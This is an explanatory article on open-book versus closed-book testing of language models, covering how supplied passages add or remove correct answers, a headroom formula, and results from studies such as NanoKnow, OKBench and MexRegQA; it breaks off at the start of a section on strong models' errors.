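# Open-book and closed-book evaluation of language models: when supplied text helps and when it misleads

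## What do open-book and closed-book mean when a language model is tested?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict missing or following words. This training enables it to answer questions. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right.

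In a closed-book test, a language model receives only the question, plus any answer options, and must answer from what it learned in training. In an open-book test, the evaluator also puts reference text in the prompt (the input that the model processes before it answers). In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that the terms come from exams in which students may or may not open their books. The same dataset can be used for either kind of test. Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries, comes with a document for each question, and Jurafsky and Martin count it as open-book if the evaluator gives the model the document and closed-book if not.

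The difference between the open-book and closed-book scores is the net effect of the supplied text, which can help a model answer some questions correctly but can also lead it away from answers it had right.

### What a closed-book test measures

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state without being given any text. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that store what the model retains.

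Closed-book scores depend heavily on what the training text contains. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the public training text of nanochat, a family of small models, for the answers to 3,610 Natural Questions items and found support for 66.2% of them. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 19.6% closed-book on those questions and 0.8% on the rest. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports results for models trained on anonymised text. On LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, one such model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.8% closed-book, compared with 40.3% for its counterpart trained on ordinary text.

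A model cannot always answer a question whose answer is in its training text; otherwise, the nanochat model would have scored far higher than 19.6%. Jurafsky and Martin note that models sometimes answer wrongly even when the correct fact is in their parameters. Parametric knowledge therefore means what a model can produce when asked, which may be less than what it stores.

A question is known to a model if the model answers it correctly closed-book, and unknown otherwise. On multiple-choice tests, this definition slightly overcounts known questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options will get about a quarter of them right.

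### One question, six prompts

Natural Questions includes the question "When was the last time anyone was on the moon?", with December 1972 as the listed answer. Gu and colleagues matched the question to a sentence in nanochat's training text that would make a good reference passage. An evaluator could ask a model the question in at least these six ways.

| Prompt | Text placed before the question | What the text offers |
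|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | Nothing; the model has to recall the date |
| Gold passage | "No one has walked on the Moon since December 1972." | The answer |
| Retrieved passage | Whatever a search system returns for the question | The answer, if the search went well |
| Irrelevant passage | "Brewers add hops during the boil." | Nothing |
| Insufficient passage | "Apollo 17 was the last landing mission of the Apollo programme." | The right subject, but no date |
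| Contradictory passage | "No one has walked on the Moon since December 1975." | A different answer |

Open-book prompts usually have a simple layout. The sample prompt in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook contains the passages, an instruction to answer based on them, and the question, in that order.

The labels describe different properties. "Gold" means that someone chose the passage because it contains the answer; many papers call it the oracle passage. "Retrieved" describes only where the text came from. A search for the Moon question might return The Planetary Society's page on Apollo 17, which states that nobody has set foot there since Gene Cernan boarded the lunar module on 14 December 1972. It might equally return a NASA paragraph on the danger that moonquakes pose to astronauts. The NASA paragraph would be a distractor, which is an irrelevant passage similar enough to a relevant one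 for a search system to return it. A search about the Moon would not return the passage on brewing, so a test that uses only passages like that one is easier than the conditions a deployed system meets.

Insufficient text can be more treacherous than irrelevant text. Four astronauts flew to the Moon and back in April 2026 on the Artemis II mission, as Cutmore (2026), in *Artemis II in pictures*, reports, and they did not land. A sentence about that flight is true, recent and on the subject, and it does not settle when anyone last stood on the surface. A model that reads it carelessly will answer "April 2026". (The answer key has a limited life of its own, since NASA hopes to attempt a landing as early as 2028.)

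A passage is contradictory if it supports an answer different from the one the model gives closed-book, so the same passage can be contradictory for one model and not for another. A contradictory passage is not necessarily false. If a model answers "1969" closed-book, the gold passage is contradictory, and the model should follow it. The doctored sentence about 1975 is contradictory for a model that answers "December 1972", and following it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

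In all the open-book prompts, the evaluator decides what the model reads, even when a search system picks the passage. A model that writes its own queries and chooses which results to open is taking a different test, because its score also depends on how well it searches.

### How the two modes came about

Open-book testing came first, under the name of reading comprehension. Jurafsky and Martin recount that in 1999, Hirschman and colleagues took 120 passages written for American schoolchildren, with five questions on each, and tried to build a program that could answer them. The SQuAD dataset later made this format standard for neural networks. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying online workers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. Prior knowledge mattered little because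 every answer was a piece of the paragraph, though Rajpurkar and colleagues judged that 9.1% of a sample required some knowledge of the world to connect the question's wording with the passage's.

The phrase "open book" entered the name of a dataset in 2018, with a narrower sense than it has now. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) had in mind an exam that allows the textbook because it tests whether students can apply it. Their "book" was a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, and their dataset, OpenBookQA, had 5,957 multiple-choice questions written from those facts. They deliberately wrote questions that the book alone could not answer. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through, and the answer is a steel spoon. The book supplies the fact that metal conducts heat, but the reader has to know that steel is a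 metal. In their experiments, supplying the relevant fact improved accuracy by about 5%. When they also supplied the second piece of knowledge that the question's author had in mind, accuracy reached 76%, well below the human figure of about 92%. The dataset's name can mislead readers of benchmark tables, because a model that sees only the questions and options is taking a closed-book test.

The term "closed-book" came from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They took T5, a Google language model available in several sizes, and trained it further on questions and answers, withholding the documents that came with the questions. They called the task closed-book question answering and compared it to an exam for which the student has to memorise everything in advance. Larger versions answered more questions correctly. On TriviaQA, a set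 of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. Roberts and colleagues used "open-book" to mean a system that finds its own evidence in an outside source, which is broader than having an evaluator supply the text.

A few months later, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined the two approaches. Its system searched 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia and passed the best matches to a language model, which wrote the answer. This arrangement is now commonly called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The paper's results table compares "closed book" and "open book" systems. On Natural Questions, the new system scored 44.5%, against 34.5% for the largest T5 working from memory. That ten-point gap reflects both the retrieved passages and other differences between the systems,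 including their language models and training. An open-book score also always includes some parametric knowledge. Lewis and colleagues found that their system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

### Deciding what counts as right

To measure the effect of the supplied text, a study must keep the model, the questions and the marking rule the same. The oldest marking rule is exact match, which accepts only answers that match a listed one, but studies differ in how strictly they apply it. Rajpurkar and colleagues ignored punctuation and articles but otherwise required the whole answer to match, while Gu and colleagues required only that a listed answer appear somewhere in the output. If the listed answer is "December 1972", then "It was in December 1972, during Apollo 17" is wrong under the first version and right under the second, while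 "Dec. 14, 1972" is wrong under both.

Exact-match scoring marks some correct answers wrong. People scored only 77.0% by this measure on SQuAD, mostly because they highlighted a few more or fewer words than the answer key. Roberts and colleagues read 150 closed-book answers that had been automatically marked wrong and found that 62% were actually wrong. The rest included correct answers worded differently from the key, correct answers missing from the key, and answers to questions that couldn't be settled without a date or context. They expected this problem to affect open-book systems less, which is plausible because a model that copies from a passage tends to reproduce the key's wording.

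The main alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct by comparing it with the key. The choice of scoring rule can change how much the supplied text appears to help. In Gu and colleagues' results, giving one nanochat model a passage from the training text raised its accuracy on Natural Questions by 31.8 points under exact match (from 19.8% to 51.6%), but by 26.6 points when an LLM judge scored the same answers (from 22.6% to 49.2%).

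A model may also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says the information is missing. Abstention counts as a failure under ordinary accuracy, so a model's score drops if it gives the right date without a passage but declines to answer after reading an insufficient one.

### Gained and lost answers

With both tests marked, every question falls into one of four cells.

| | Right open-book | Wrong or declined open-book |
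|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | Right in both | Lost |
| **Wrong or declined closed-book** | Gained | Wrong in both |

Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions right in both modes plus the share lost. Open-book accuracy is the share right in both plus the share gained. Subtract the first from the second and the common term drops out:

change in accuracy = share gained − share lost

Most published comparisons report only the net change in accuracy. A rise of ten points could come from ten gained answers per hundred questions and no losses, or from thirty gained and twenty lost, and a user would have good reason to prefer the first system. Chance alone can also produce both gains and losses. A model guessing at random among four options, with and without the text, would on average gain 18.75% of the questions and lose 18.75%, for no net change. This is one reason the table needs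 a statistical test.

*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, an early paper by Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), did report the two sides separately, as the identity requires. It tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. BERT is now a historical system, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The questions were 34,039 facts from a collection called T-REx, each phrased as a sentence with a blank for one word. For "Allan Sandage works in the field of", BERT alone filled in "engineering". With a retrieved passage about variable stars in another galaxy, it filled in "astronomy", a gained answer, even though the passage concerned other astronomers.

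Petroni and colleagues tried four kinds of passage. The oracle text, the closest to a gold passage, was the Wikipedia snippet that came with each fact, and it often contained the answer. The retrieved text was the first paragraph a search system returned. The generated text was five sentences that another language model wrote, starting from the question. The irrelevant text was a snippet from a different question of the same type, so it offered a plausible wrong answer.

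| Passage | Closed-book (%) | Open-book (%) | Gained (%) | Lost (%) | Gained − lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (oracle) | 32.3 | 62.6 | 34.0 | 3.6 | +30.4 | +30.3 |
| Retrieved | 32.3 | 43.1 | 17.2 | 6.3 | +10.9 | +10.8 |
| Generated | 32.3 | 31.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Irrelevant | 32.3 | 31.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The last two columns agree to within a tenth of a point, as they should after rounding. In the bottom rows, generated text changed net accuracy by barely a point, even though the answers to 15.2% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

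BERT answered 32.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. When given retrieved text, it got about one in five of those questions wrong (6.3% of all questions). With gold text it got about one in nine wrong, and nearly all of those passages contained the answer. With retrieved text, most of these new errors (3.9 of the 6.3 points) came from passages that lacked the answer.

Irrelevant text had little effect on BERT's accuracy when Petroni and colleagues marked the passage and the question as separate segments. When they combined the two into one segment, irrelevant passages cut average accuracy across the whole LAMA collection, of which T-REx is the largest part, by 12.4 points instead of 0.5. They hypothesize that BERT may have learned to discount unrelated passages because its training included judging whether one block of text follows another. RoBERTa, a similar model trained without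 that exercise, was more easily misled.

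## How much does accuracy rise when the right passage is supplied?

Capable models answer most factual questions correctly when the prompt contains a passage with the answer, and sometimes they answer all of them. How much the passage adds therefore depends largely on how many of the questions the model already knew. Splitting the questions into known and unknown makes this exact:

change in accuracy = (share unknown × fraction of those gained) − (share known × fraction of those lost)

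Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions correctly without the passages. When it gets the passages, it correctly answers 95% of the questions it had missed, but misses 1% of those it had answered correctly. Its accuracy rises by 75.8 points. If it had answered 80% correctly without the passages, the same two percentages would give a rise of only 18.2 points.

### Facts from one day's news

A model cannot learn from its training text about events that happened after that text ends. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to turn such events into a benchmark. The program collects the articles that 29 news sources published in the previous 24 hours. GPT-4.1 then writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, and a second prompt removes unclear ones. A day's questions cost about $4. One of them asks what percentage of GDP Keir Starmer had announced that the UK would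 spend on defence, as of 26 February 2025.

Li and colleagues tested models on 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025, first closed-book and then with the article each question was based on. They also ran a version without answer options. The table gives their results for Google's Gemma 3 family and GPT-4o.

| Model | Multiple choice, closed-book (%) | With article (%) | Gain | Open-ended, closed-book (%) | With article (%) | Gain |
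|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1 | 59.1 | +28.0 | 4.6 | 70.1 | +65.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2 | 94.1 | +49.9 | 10.5 | 86.1 | +75.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.3 | 95.8 | +42.5 | 14.2 | 89.8 | +75.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0 | 96.2 | +42.2 | 17.2 | 89.8 | +72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 96.6 | +36.6 | 17.7 | 91.8 | +74.1 |

On the open-ended questions, the largest model gained more from the article than the smallest in all three families. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma gained seven points more than the 1-billion one, the largest Qwen 2.5 model gained about 77 points and the smallest 66, and Llama's 70-billion model gained 74 and its 1-billion model 72. Larger models had little closed-book advantage because none of the models had seen the day's news. Gemma 27B led Gemma 1B by only 12.6 points on the open-ended news questions, compared with 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark of long-established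 knowledge. Because the models differed so little in what they knew, the gain depended more on how well they read, and models of about one billion parameters or fewer got less out of the article.

A closed-book score of 54% looks high for news that the model could not have seen, partly because guessing among four options would score 25% on average. Some questions also concern long-running stories, and others aren't about news at all, such as "When was George Foreman born?". Four graduate students reviewed 200 questions from a later day and judged only 66% to be both clear and answerable solely from that day's news. The multiple-choice gains therefore probably understate how much an article helps with a fact that is new to the model.

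The gains on open-ended questions are probably overstated, because the judge accepts only the article's own phrase (ignoring case and punctuation), and a model with the article in its prompt can copy it.

Li and colleagues report only net changes in accuracy, but their figures limit how many answers could have gone from right to wrong when the passage was supplied. Each of those answers is an open-book error, so their share can't exceed the open-book error rate. For Gemma 27B on multiple choice, that rate is 3.8%, so the model went from wrong to right on between 42.2% and 46.0% of the questions and from right to wrong on at most 3.8%.

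They also replaced the source article with articles that a search system returned. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.9% closed-book (oddly, lower than the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family), 94.8% with the source article, and 93.5% with the top three results from a keyword search of that day's news. Those three results included the source article for only 69% of the questions. If the model had answered all of those correctly and matched its closed-book score on the rest, it would have scored about 79%, so other articles must have supplied many of the answers, as one would expect when several outlets cover the same event. With a weaker search system that returned only one article from a ten-day collection, the model scored just 57.5%, a gain of 27 points over closed-book, compared with 64 points with the source article.

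Commercial chatbots that find their own sources now answer questions on recent news about as accurately as these models did when given the source article. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 88.1% on questions written daily and about 95% for the best systems.

### When every passage contains the whole answer

The most complete gains come from a small benchmark on Mexican financial regulation. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, began with 192 questions in Spanish on topics such as statutory deadlines, monetary thresholds and which institution is responsible for what. A search of official texts returned at least one extract for 135 of them. AI agents found that the extracts contained every fact needed to answer only 98 of those. Ten models answered those 98 questions with and without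 the extracts.

| Model | Known questions | Lost | Unknown questions | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 0 | 82 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 0 | 70 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 0 | 62 | 62 |
| All ten models together | 269 | 0 | 711 | 705 |

The models answered 16% to 37% of the questions correctly closed-book and 97% to 100% open-book. With the passage, every model correctly answered nearly all the questions it had missed without it, so the differences in gains came almost entirely from differences in closed-book accuracy. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest closed-book accuracy and therefore the largest gain.

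No model gave a wrong open-book answer to a question it had answered correctly closed-book. Hu and colleagues call this a weak test because the ten models gave only six wrong open-book answers in total, so there could have been at most six such losses. But the loss rate is better measured against the 269 correct closed-book answers, and a true rate of 2% would have produced about five losses. All 269 answers, however, come from the same 98 questions, which had passed a demanding filter.

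Several features made the result possible. The passages were short, with at most three extracts and a median total of about 5,600 characters, so the model had little to search through. The answers were specific facts that appear explicitly in an official text. All the models had at least 27 billion parameters. Most importantly, the audit had removed the questions whose passages were incomplete. On 13 questions whose extracts contained only part of the answer, Llama 4 Maverick got seven right.

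The near-perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the agents doing the audit could see how earlier models had answered and whether the judges had marked them right. Two of those models had failed the same 16 questions. The agents found that 13 of these lacked the evidence and two were badly constructed, and they corrected an outdated answer key for the last, so none still counted as a failure. However, a program confirmed that every quotation the agents relied on appeared in the extracts. Six models that Hu and colleagues added after the audit also scored between 95 and 98 out of 98, so this selection of questions can't explain the whole result.

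The gains may also be somewhat too large because the closed-book prompt allowed the models to decline, while the open-book prompt told them always to answer. On 56 other questions, where the search had found nothing, two of the ten models scored 11 and 13 points higher when the prompt required an answer. Stronger models would have had less to gain. Claude Fable 5 answered 65 of the 98 questions correctly closed-book, though in a different test setup, so its score could rise by at most 34 points.

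### Long pages and answers with several parts

Even when a passage contains the answer, the model may still have a lot of work to do. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) has 9,045 questions written from Wikipedia tables, each answered by a list of three to ten items. Some ask for a plain list, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. Others also ask for details of each item, such as who received each nomination and whether they won. The F1 score gives partial credit and falls when a model omits correct items or adds wrong ones. In the open-book test, the model received the Wikipedia page that the question came from, cut to a maximum length for some models.

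| Model | Plain lists, closed-book | With page | Gain | Lists with details, closed-book | With page | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 86.0 | +43.0 | 22.4 | 82.8 | +60.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0 | 83.2 | +61.2 | 7.3 | 76.6 | +69.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 5.1 | 43.7 | +38.6 | 0.5 | 28.7 | +28.2 |

Supplying the page raised the scores of the nine models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested by 34 to 65 points. Opus gained more on the detailed lists than on the plain ones, because it could recall less of them from memory but could find nearly all the answers once it had the page. Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, could recall almost nothing of either kind and gained less on the detailed lists, because it had trouble picking out and combining the entries. A question can be both harder to answer from memory, which increases the gain, and harder to answer from the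 page, which reduces it.

Supplying the right text can raise accuracy to nearly 100% even when a question requires combining facts. *CORTEX* (2026) includes questions that require a model to connect two documents. GPT-5.4 answered 47.2% of them correctly closed-book and 96.1% when given both documents. In ListQA, however, the strongest model given a full page still fell about 15 points short of a perfect score, probably because it had to find every qualifying row of a table and exclude the rest.

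### Text that the model has already trained on

Supplying news articles helps because the model has never seen them. A passage the model trained on is less obviously useful, since training is supposed to have stored its content in the model's parameters.

Ciosici, Cecil and colleagues (2021), in *Perhaps PTLMs Should Go to School*, compared training a model on a textbook with supplying it a passage from the book. They took the review questions from two introductory college textbooks, one on American government and one on US history, and rewrote them as true/false statements, half of them true. T5, the Google model that Roberts and colleagues had used for the first closed-book tests, scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Further training on the textbooks raised that to 56% at best and made no difference on some sets of statements. T5 reached about 60% when a search system supplied a paragraph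 from the book, and between 69% and 74%, depending on the set, when a person had picked the paragraph.

T5 scored 2 to 13 points lower when it was trained on the book and then given the paragraph than when it was given the paragraph alone. It evidently learned the textbook's wording but not how to use its content. T5 dates from 2019, the version tested had 3 billion parameters, and a few hundred thousand words is very little text to learn a subject from, so the result may not hold for modern training.

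Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, tested this at a much larger scale. They trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, on public collections of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, then searched the same collections at test time. One small model found the 100 documents closest to each question, another ranked them by relevance, and the best went into the prompt. The gains are smaller than those from gold passages because these passages were retrieved. The table shows the smallest and largest models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions in many subjects (gains calculated before rounding).

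| Subject group | 6.4B, closed-book (%) | With retrieval (%) | Gain | 77.8B, closed-book (%) | With retrieval (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 42.5 | 54.9 | +12.5 | 70.6 | 77.1 | +6.5 |
| Humanities | 52.8 | 60.1 | +7.4 | 78.7 | 81.7 | +3.0 |
| Social sciences | 54.2 | 65.6 | +11.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 | +4.5 |
| Other (health, business, miscellaneous) | 48.3 | 64.2 | +15.8 | 75.2 | 82.7 | +7.6 |
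| All | 48.7 | 60.6 | +11.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 | +5.5 |

Fang and colleagues estimated that achieving these gains closed-book would take 4.9 times as much training computation on average, but only 2.9 times as much for the largest model.

The gains remained in tests of two simpler explanations. The smaller models had trained on only part of the collections, so the search might have helped by supplying new text. But when Fang and colleagues restricted the search to the exact text that the smallest model had trained on, that model still scored 58.6% on MMLU, ten points above its closed-book score. The search might also have found the test questions with their answers, since 14.1% of MMLU appears somewhere in the collections, but removing documents that shared long stretches of wording with the questions hardly changed the MMLU results.

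The nanochat experiments also showed that training leaves behind information a model can use when it reads the text again. On SQuAD questions, those models did even better when given the original paragraph each question was written about. Gu and colleagues compare that paragraph to an answer booklet rather than a textbook.

Fang and colleagues also found that, in their comparison of the smaller models, retrieval changed the answers to 28.1% of MMLU questions. If that figure is for the 6.4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose by 11.9 points, then retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 8.1% of the questions. The share is probably lower, because some changes would have been from one wrong answer to another.

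### Which questions gain most

Rare facts gain as dramatically as recent ones. Fang and colleagues gave retrieved documents to Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta, and tested it on four benchmarks. (Llama's training text isn't public, but it probably overlaps heavily with the collections they searched.)

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Closed-book (%) | With retrieval (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
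| SimpleQA | Short, obscure facts | 1.5 | 74.0 | +72.5 |
| MATH-500 | Solutions to mathematics problems | 48.7 | 56.8 | +8.1 |
| MMLU | Exam answers in many subjects | 71.6 | 77.7 | +6.1 |
| GPQA | Answers to graduate-level science questions | 30.6 | 34.8 | +4.2 |

Supplying text raises accuracy a lot on SimpleQA because the model can answer almost none of the questions without it, and some document plainly states each answer. Over 70% of the answers are on Wikipedia. The gain also depends on the text reaching the model intact. The model scored 55.4% with a commonly used copy of Wikipedia from 2023, and 69.0% with a newer copy that preserved more of the tables and information boxes. Adding the other web pages listed as sources in SimpleQA raised the score to 85.2%.

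Accuracy also rises a lot on questions about a particular document, because nobody can answer them reliably without it. *Language Models as Science Tutors* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions about textbook chapters. Giving GPT-4 the chapter raised its score from 63.0 to 89.6 on questions that depended on the chapter and were answered in it. On questions that made sense on their own, the score went from 87.5 to 88.0. GPT-4 is an old model, but the comparison is useful because both kinds of question came from the same benchmark.

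The small gains on GPQA and MATH-500 suggest that questions requiring reasoning benefit least. A passage can state that metal conducts heat, but it rarely contains a worked solution to the exact problem on the test. The small gains also reflect how well the search worked, since Fang and colleagues did not have a gold passage for each question.

A question's subject is a poor guide to whether it needs reasoning. In the MMLU results, science and mathematics gained more than the humanities at both model sizes. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model, the ten subjects with the largest gains included medical genetics, world religions, philosophy and college physics. Within GPQA, physics rose by 7.7 points and biology by only 0.5. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, and that reading extra text may give the model more opportunity to process the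 problem. Another reason is that many science questions depend on a formula or definition that the model has failed to recall. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this. It found that missing knowledge accounted for more of the failures in scientific problems than in mathematical ones, and that relevant information helped far more than prompting the model to reconsider.

For problems that require reasoning, the most useful passage may be one that explains a method. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared two kinds of text written to help with difficult problems, one giving background facts and the other explaining how to approach the problem. Both raised accuracy, but the explanations raised it more. Facts helped somewhat more on GPQA than on the other benchmarks, probably because a definition is enough to answer some of its questions.

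## Why do weaker models usually gain more?

Weaker models usually gain more mainly because they get more questions wrong without a passage, and a passage can raise accuracy only on those questions. This also explains why passages of middling quality help a weak model and harm a strong one. There are exceptions because a model has to be able to use the passage, and because a passage cannot fix some of a strong model's errors.

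### The headroom formula

In symbols, the split between known and unknown questions becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − k)·g − k·l

Here k is the share of questions the model knows, g is the fraction of unknown questions that it gets right with the passage, and l is the fraction of known questions that it gets wrong with the passage. The model's headroom, 1 − k, is the most its accuracy could rise. The table applies the formula to two invented models, a weak one that knows 20% of the questions and a strong one that knows 85%.

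| Model | Passages | k | g | l | Gained (points) | Lost (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Good | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 64.0 | 1.0 | +63.0 |
| Strong | Good | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 4.3 | +9.3 |
| Weak | Poor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 24.0 | 3.0 | +21.0 |
| Strong | Poor | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 12.8 | −8.3 |

The weak model gains more because it starts with more wrong answers to repair and fewer correct ones to spoil. With good passages, the strong model repairs 90% of its unknown questions and the weak model repairs 80%, yet the strong model gains only about a seventh as much. Poor passages repair and spoil answers at the same rates for both models, but the weak model gains 21 points and the strong one loses eight.

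Gains and losses cancel when

g/l = k/(1 − k)

The passages help if g/l is larger than the right-hand side and do harm if it is smaller. The right-hand side is 0.25 for the weak model, so passages help even if they make it miss known questions at nearly four times the rate at which they help it answer unknown ones. For the strong model, the right-hand side is 5.7. The poor passages have a ratio of 2, so they help the weak model and hurt the strong one. They would break even for a model that knew two thirds of the questions. If a company switches to a better language model, the same search system that used to raise accuracy could therefore lower it.

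If g and l were the same for every model, the gain would always fall as closed-book accuracy rose. In practice they vary. A very weak model may fail to find the answer in a passage that contains it, and a very strong model may get only those questions wrong that no passage would settle. Weaker models gain more only if the larger number of wrong answers they could correct outweighs these differences.

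The two accuracy scores alone aren't enough to calculate g and l, but dividing the net change by the headroom gives a rough estimate of g. The estimate equals g if the model lost no correct answers and is lower than g if it lost some.

### Larger models with less to gain

In Fang and colleagues' MMLU results, the difference in headroom accounts for almost all the difference in gain. Retrieval raised the smallest model's score by 11.9 points and the largest model's by only 5.5, but each model closed about 23% of its headroom.

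Two studies of British public-health guidance allow a comparison across more models. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, used a language model to help write seven-option multiple-choice questions from 687 UK government documents, then tested models on them closed-book. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, then gave 11 models passages that a search system had retrieved from the same documents. Ten of those models appear in both studies, on the same 7,929 questions. The table shows six of them, with gains calculated from the two sets of scores.

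| Model | Closed-book (%) | With retrieval (%) | Gain | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.6 | 66.4 | +18.8 | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.2 | 95.6 | +23.4 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 97.9 | +17.9 | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.8 | 98.9 | +18.1 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.7 | 98.9 | +16.2 | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.4 | 99.5 | +12.1 | 96% |

From 4 billion parameters upwards, the gain shrinks roughly in line with the room left to improve. Llama 3.3 70B used its passages best but gained least, because it had only 12.6 points to gain. With retrieval, Gemma 3 4B beat the best closed-book score in the earlier study, GPT-4.5's 92.5%.

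Gemma 3 1B is an exception, because it had by far the most room to improve but gained less than the 4-billion-parameter model. The search system doesn't explain the smaller gain, since when it returned five passages, they included the one behind the question at least 95% of the time. Even with the right text, the 1B model missed a third of the questions.

The gains for the other models are probably a little too high. Feldman and colleagues report each model's best result from several search set-ups, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions. Harris and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged about 5.5% of the questions ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a second option was as good as the listed answer. They put the highest realistic score at about 97%, but nine of the 11 models scored above that with retrieval. Presumably the passage used to write a question also points towards the listed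 answer, even when another option is as good, so some of the gain comes from matching the answer key more closely.

When models of different sizes have similar room to improve, the weaker ones don't gain more from supplied text, as happened on OKBench's open-ended questions about the day's news.

### Whether the smallest models gain most depends on the measure

How much a model knows depends partly on how often each fact appeared in its training text. Gu and colleagues could measure this for nanochat because its training text is public.

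For each question, they searched nanochat's 97 million training documents and took the 100 closest matches. They kept the documents that contained the listed answer, then used a language model to check whether the surrounding text answered the question. For "Who won last year's NCAA women's basketball?", for example, the search found the answer, "South Carolina", in a report of an unrelated defeat. The check removed such coincidental matches, and about nine tenths of the matched Natural Questions items still had at least one supporting document. The number of supporting documents, which can't exceed 100, is a rough count of how often the answer appeared in the training data.

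In the two larger sizes of nanochat, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with over 50 such documents as on questions with five or fewer. Giving the model a passage from its training text made accuracy depend less on the number of documents, especially on SQuAD, but accuracy still rose somewhat with that number. The smallest size showed no such closed-book effect. Gu and colleagues suggest that it lacks the capacity to memorise the facts however often it sees them.

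They then compared model sizes on the questions with support, using eight publicly available versions of the models. The passage was about 200 words from a training document, centred on the answer. An LLM judge scored the answers, and the table shows the average score across the versions of each size.

| Model size (parameters) | Closed-book (%) | With passage (%) | Ratio | Gain (points) | Share of headroom closed |
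|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | +1.0 | 1% |
| 1.9 billion | 22.5 | 48.4 | 2.1 | +25.9 | 33% |
| 2.2 billion | 27.7 | 52.4 | 1.9 | +24.7 | 34% |

(The ratios are Gu and colleagues' own. They calculated one for each version and averaged them, which is why the first is not simply 1.9 divided by 0.9.)

Gu and colleagues conclude from the ratios that smaller models benefit more from open-book answering. In percentage points, however, the smallest model gained the least by a wide margin. It answered almost no questions correctly closed-book, and still got 98% wrong when the answer was supplied.

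Measuring gains as a ratio favours weak models, because a model that starts at 0.9% could multiply its score by more than a hundred, while one that starts at 27.7% can't even quadruple it. The gain in points is a better guide to how many more questions a user would get answered. By that measure, the only evidence here that weaker models gain more is the one-point difference between the two larger sizes, which are too alike for it to mean much. The results on SQuAD are similar. With the original paragraphs, the gains were about 5 points for the smallest size, 57 for the middle one and 55 for the largest.

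NanoKnow also offers a small check on the formula. One 1.9-billion-parameter model, given the original SQuAD paragraphs, scored 73.6% on questions whose answers were in its training text and 68.8% on the others. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that stored and supplied knowledge complement each other. The simplest version of that idea fits the numbers well. Closed-book, the model had correctly answered 17.3% of the first group and about 1.5% of the second. If it kept all those answers and the paragraphs let it correctly answer 68% of the rest in both groups, it would score 73.5% and 68.5%. The calculation assumes no lost answers and mixes two scoring rules (the 1.5% comes from exact match), but it suggests that training on a fact need not make the model better at reading about it, and that the first group scores higher because the model could already answer more of those questions.

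### When a strong model's errors are not gaps in knowledge

With good passages, the hypothetical strong model correctly answered 90% of the questions it could not answer without them. Real strong models often do much worse, because the questions they still get wrong tend to be difficult.

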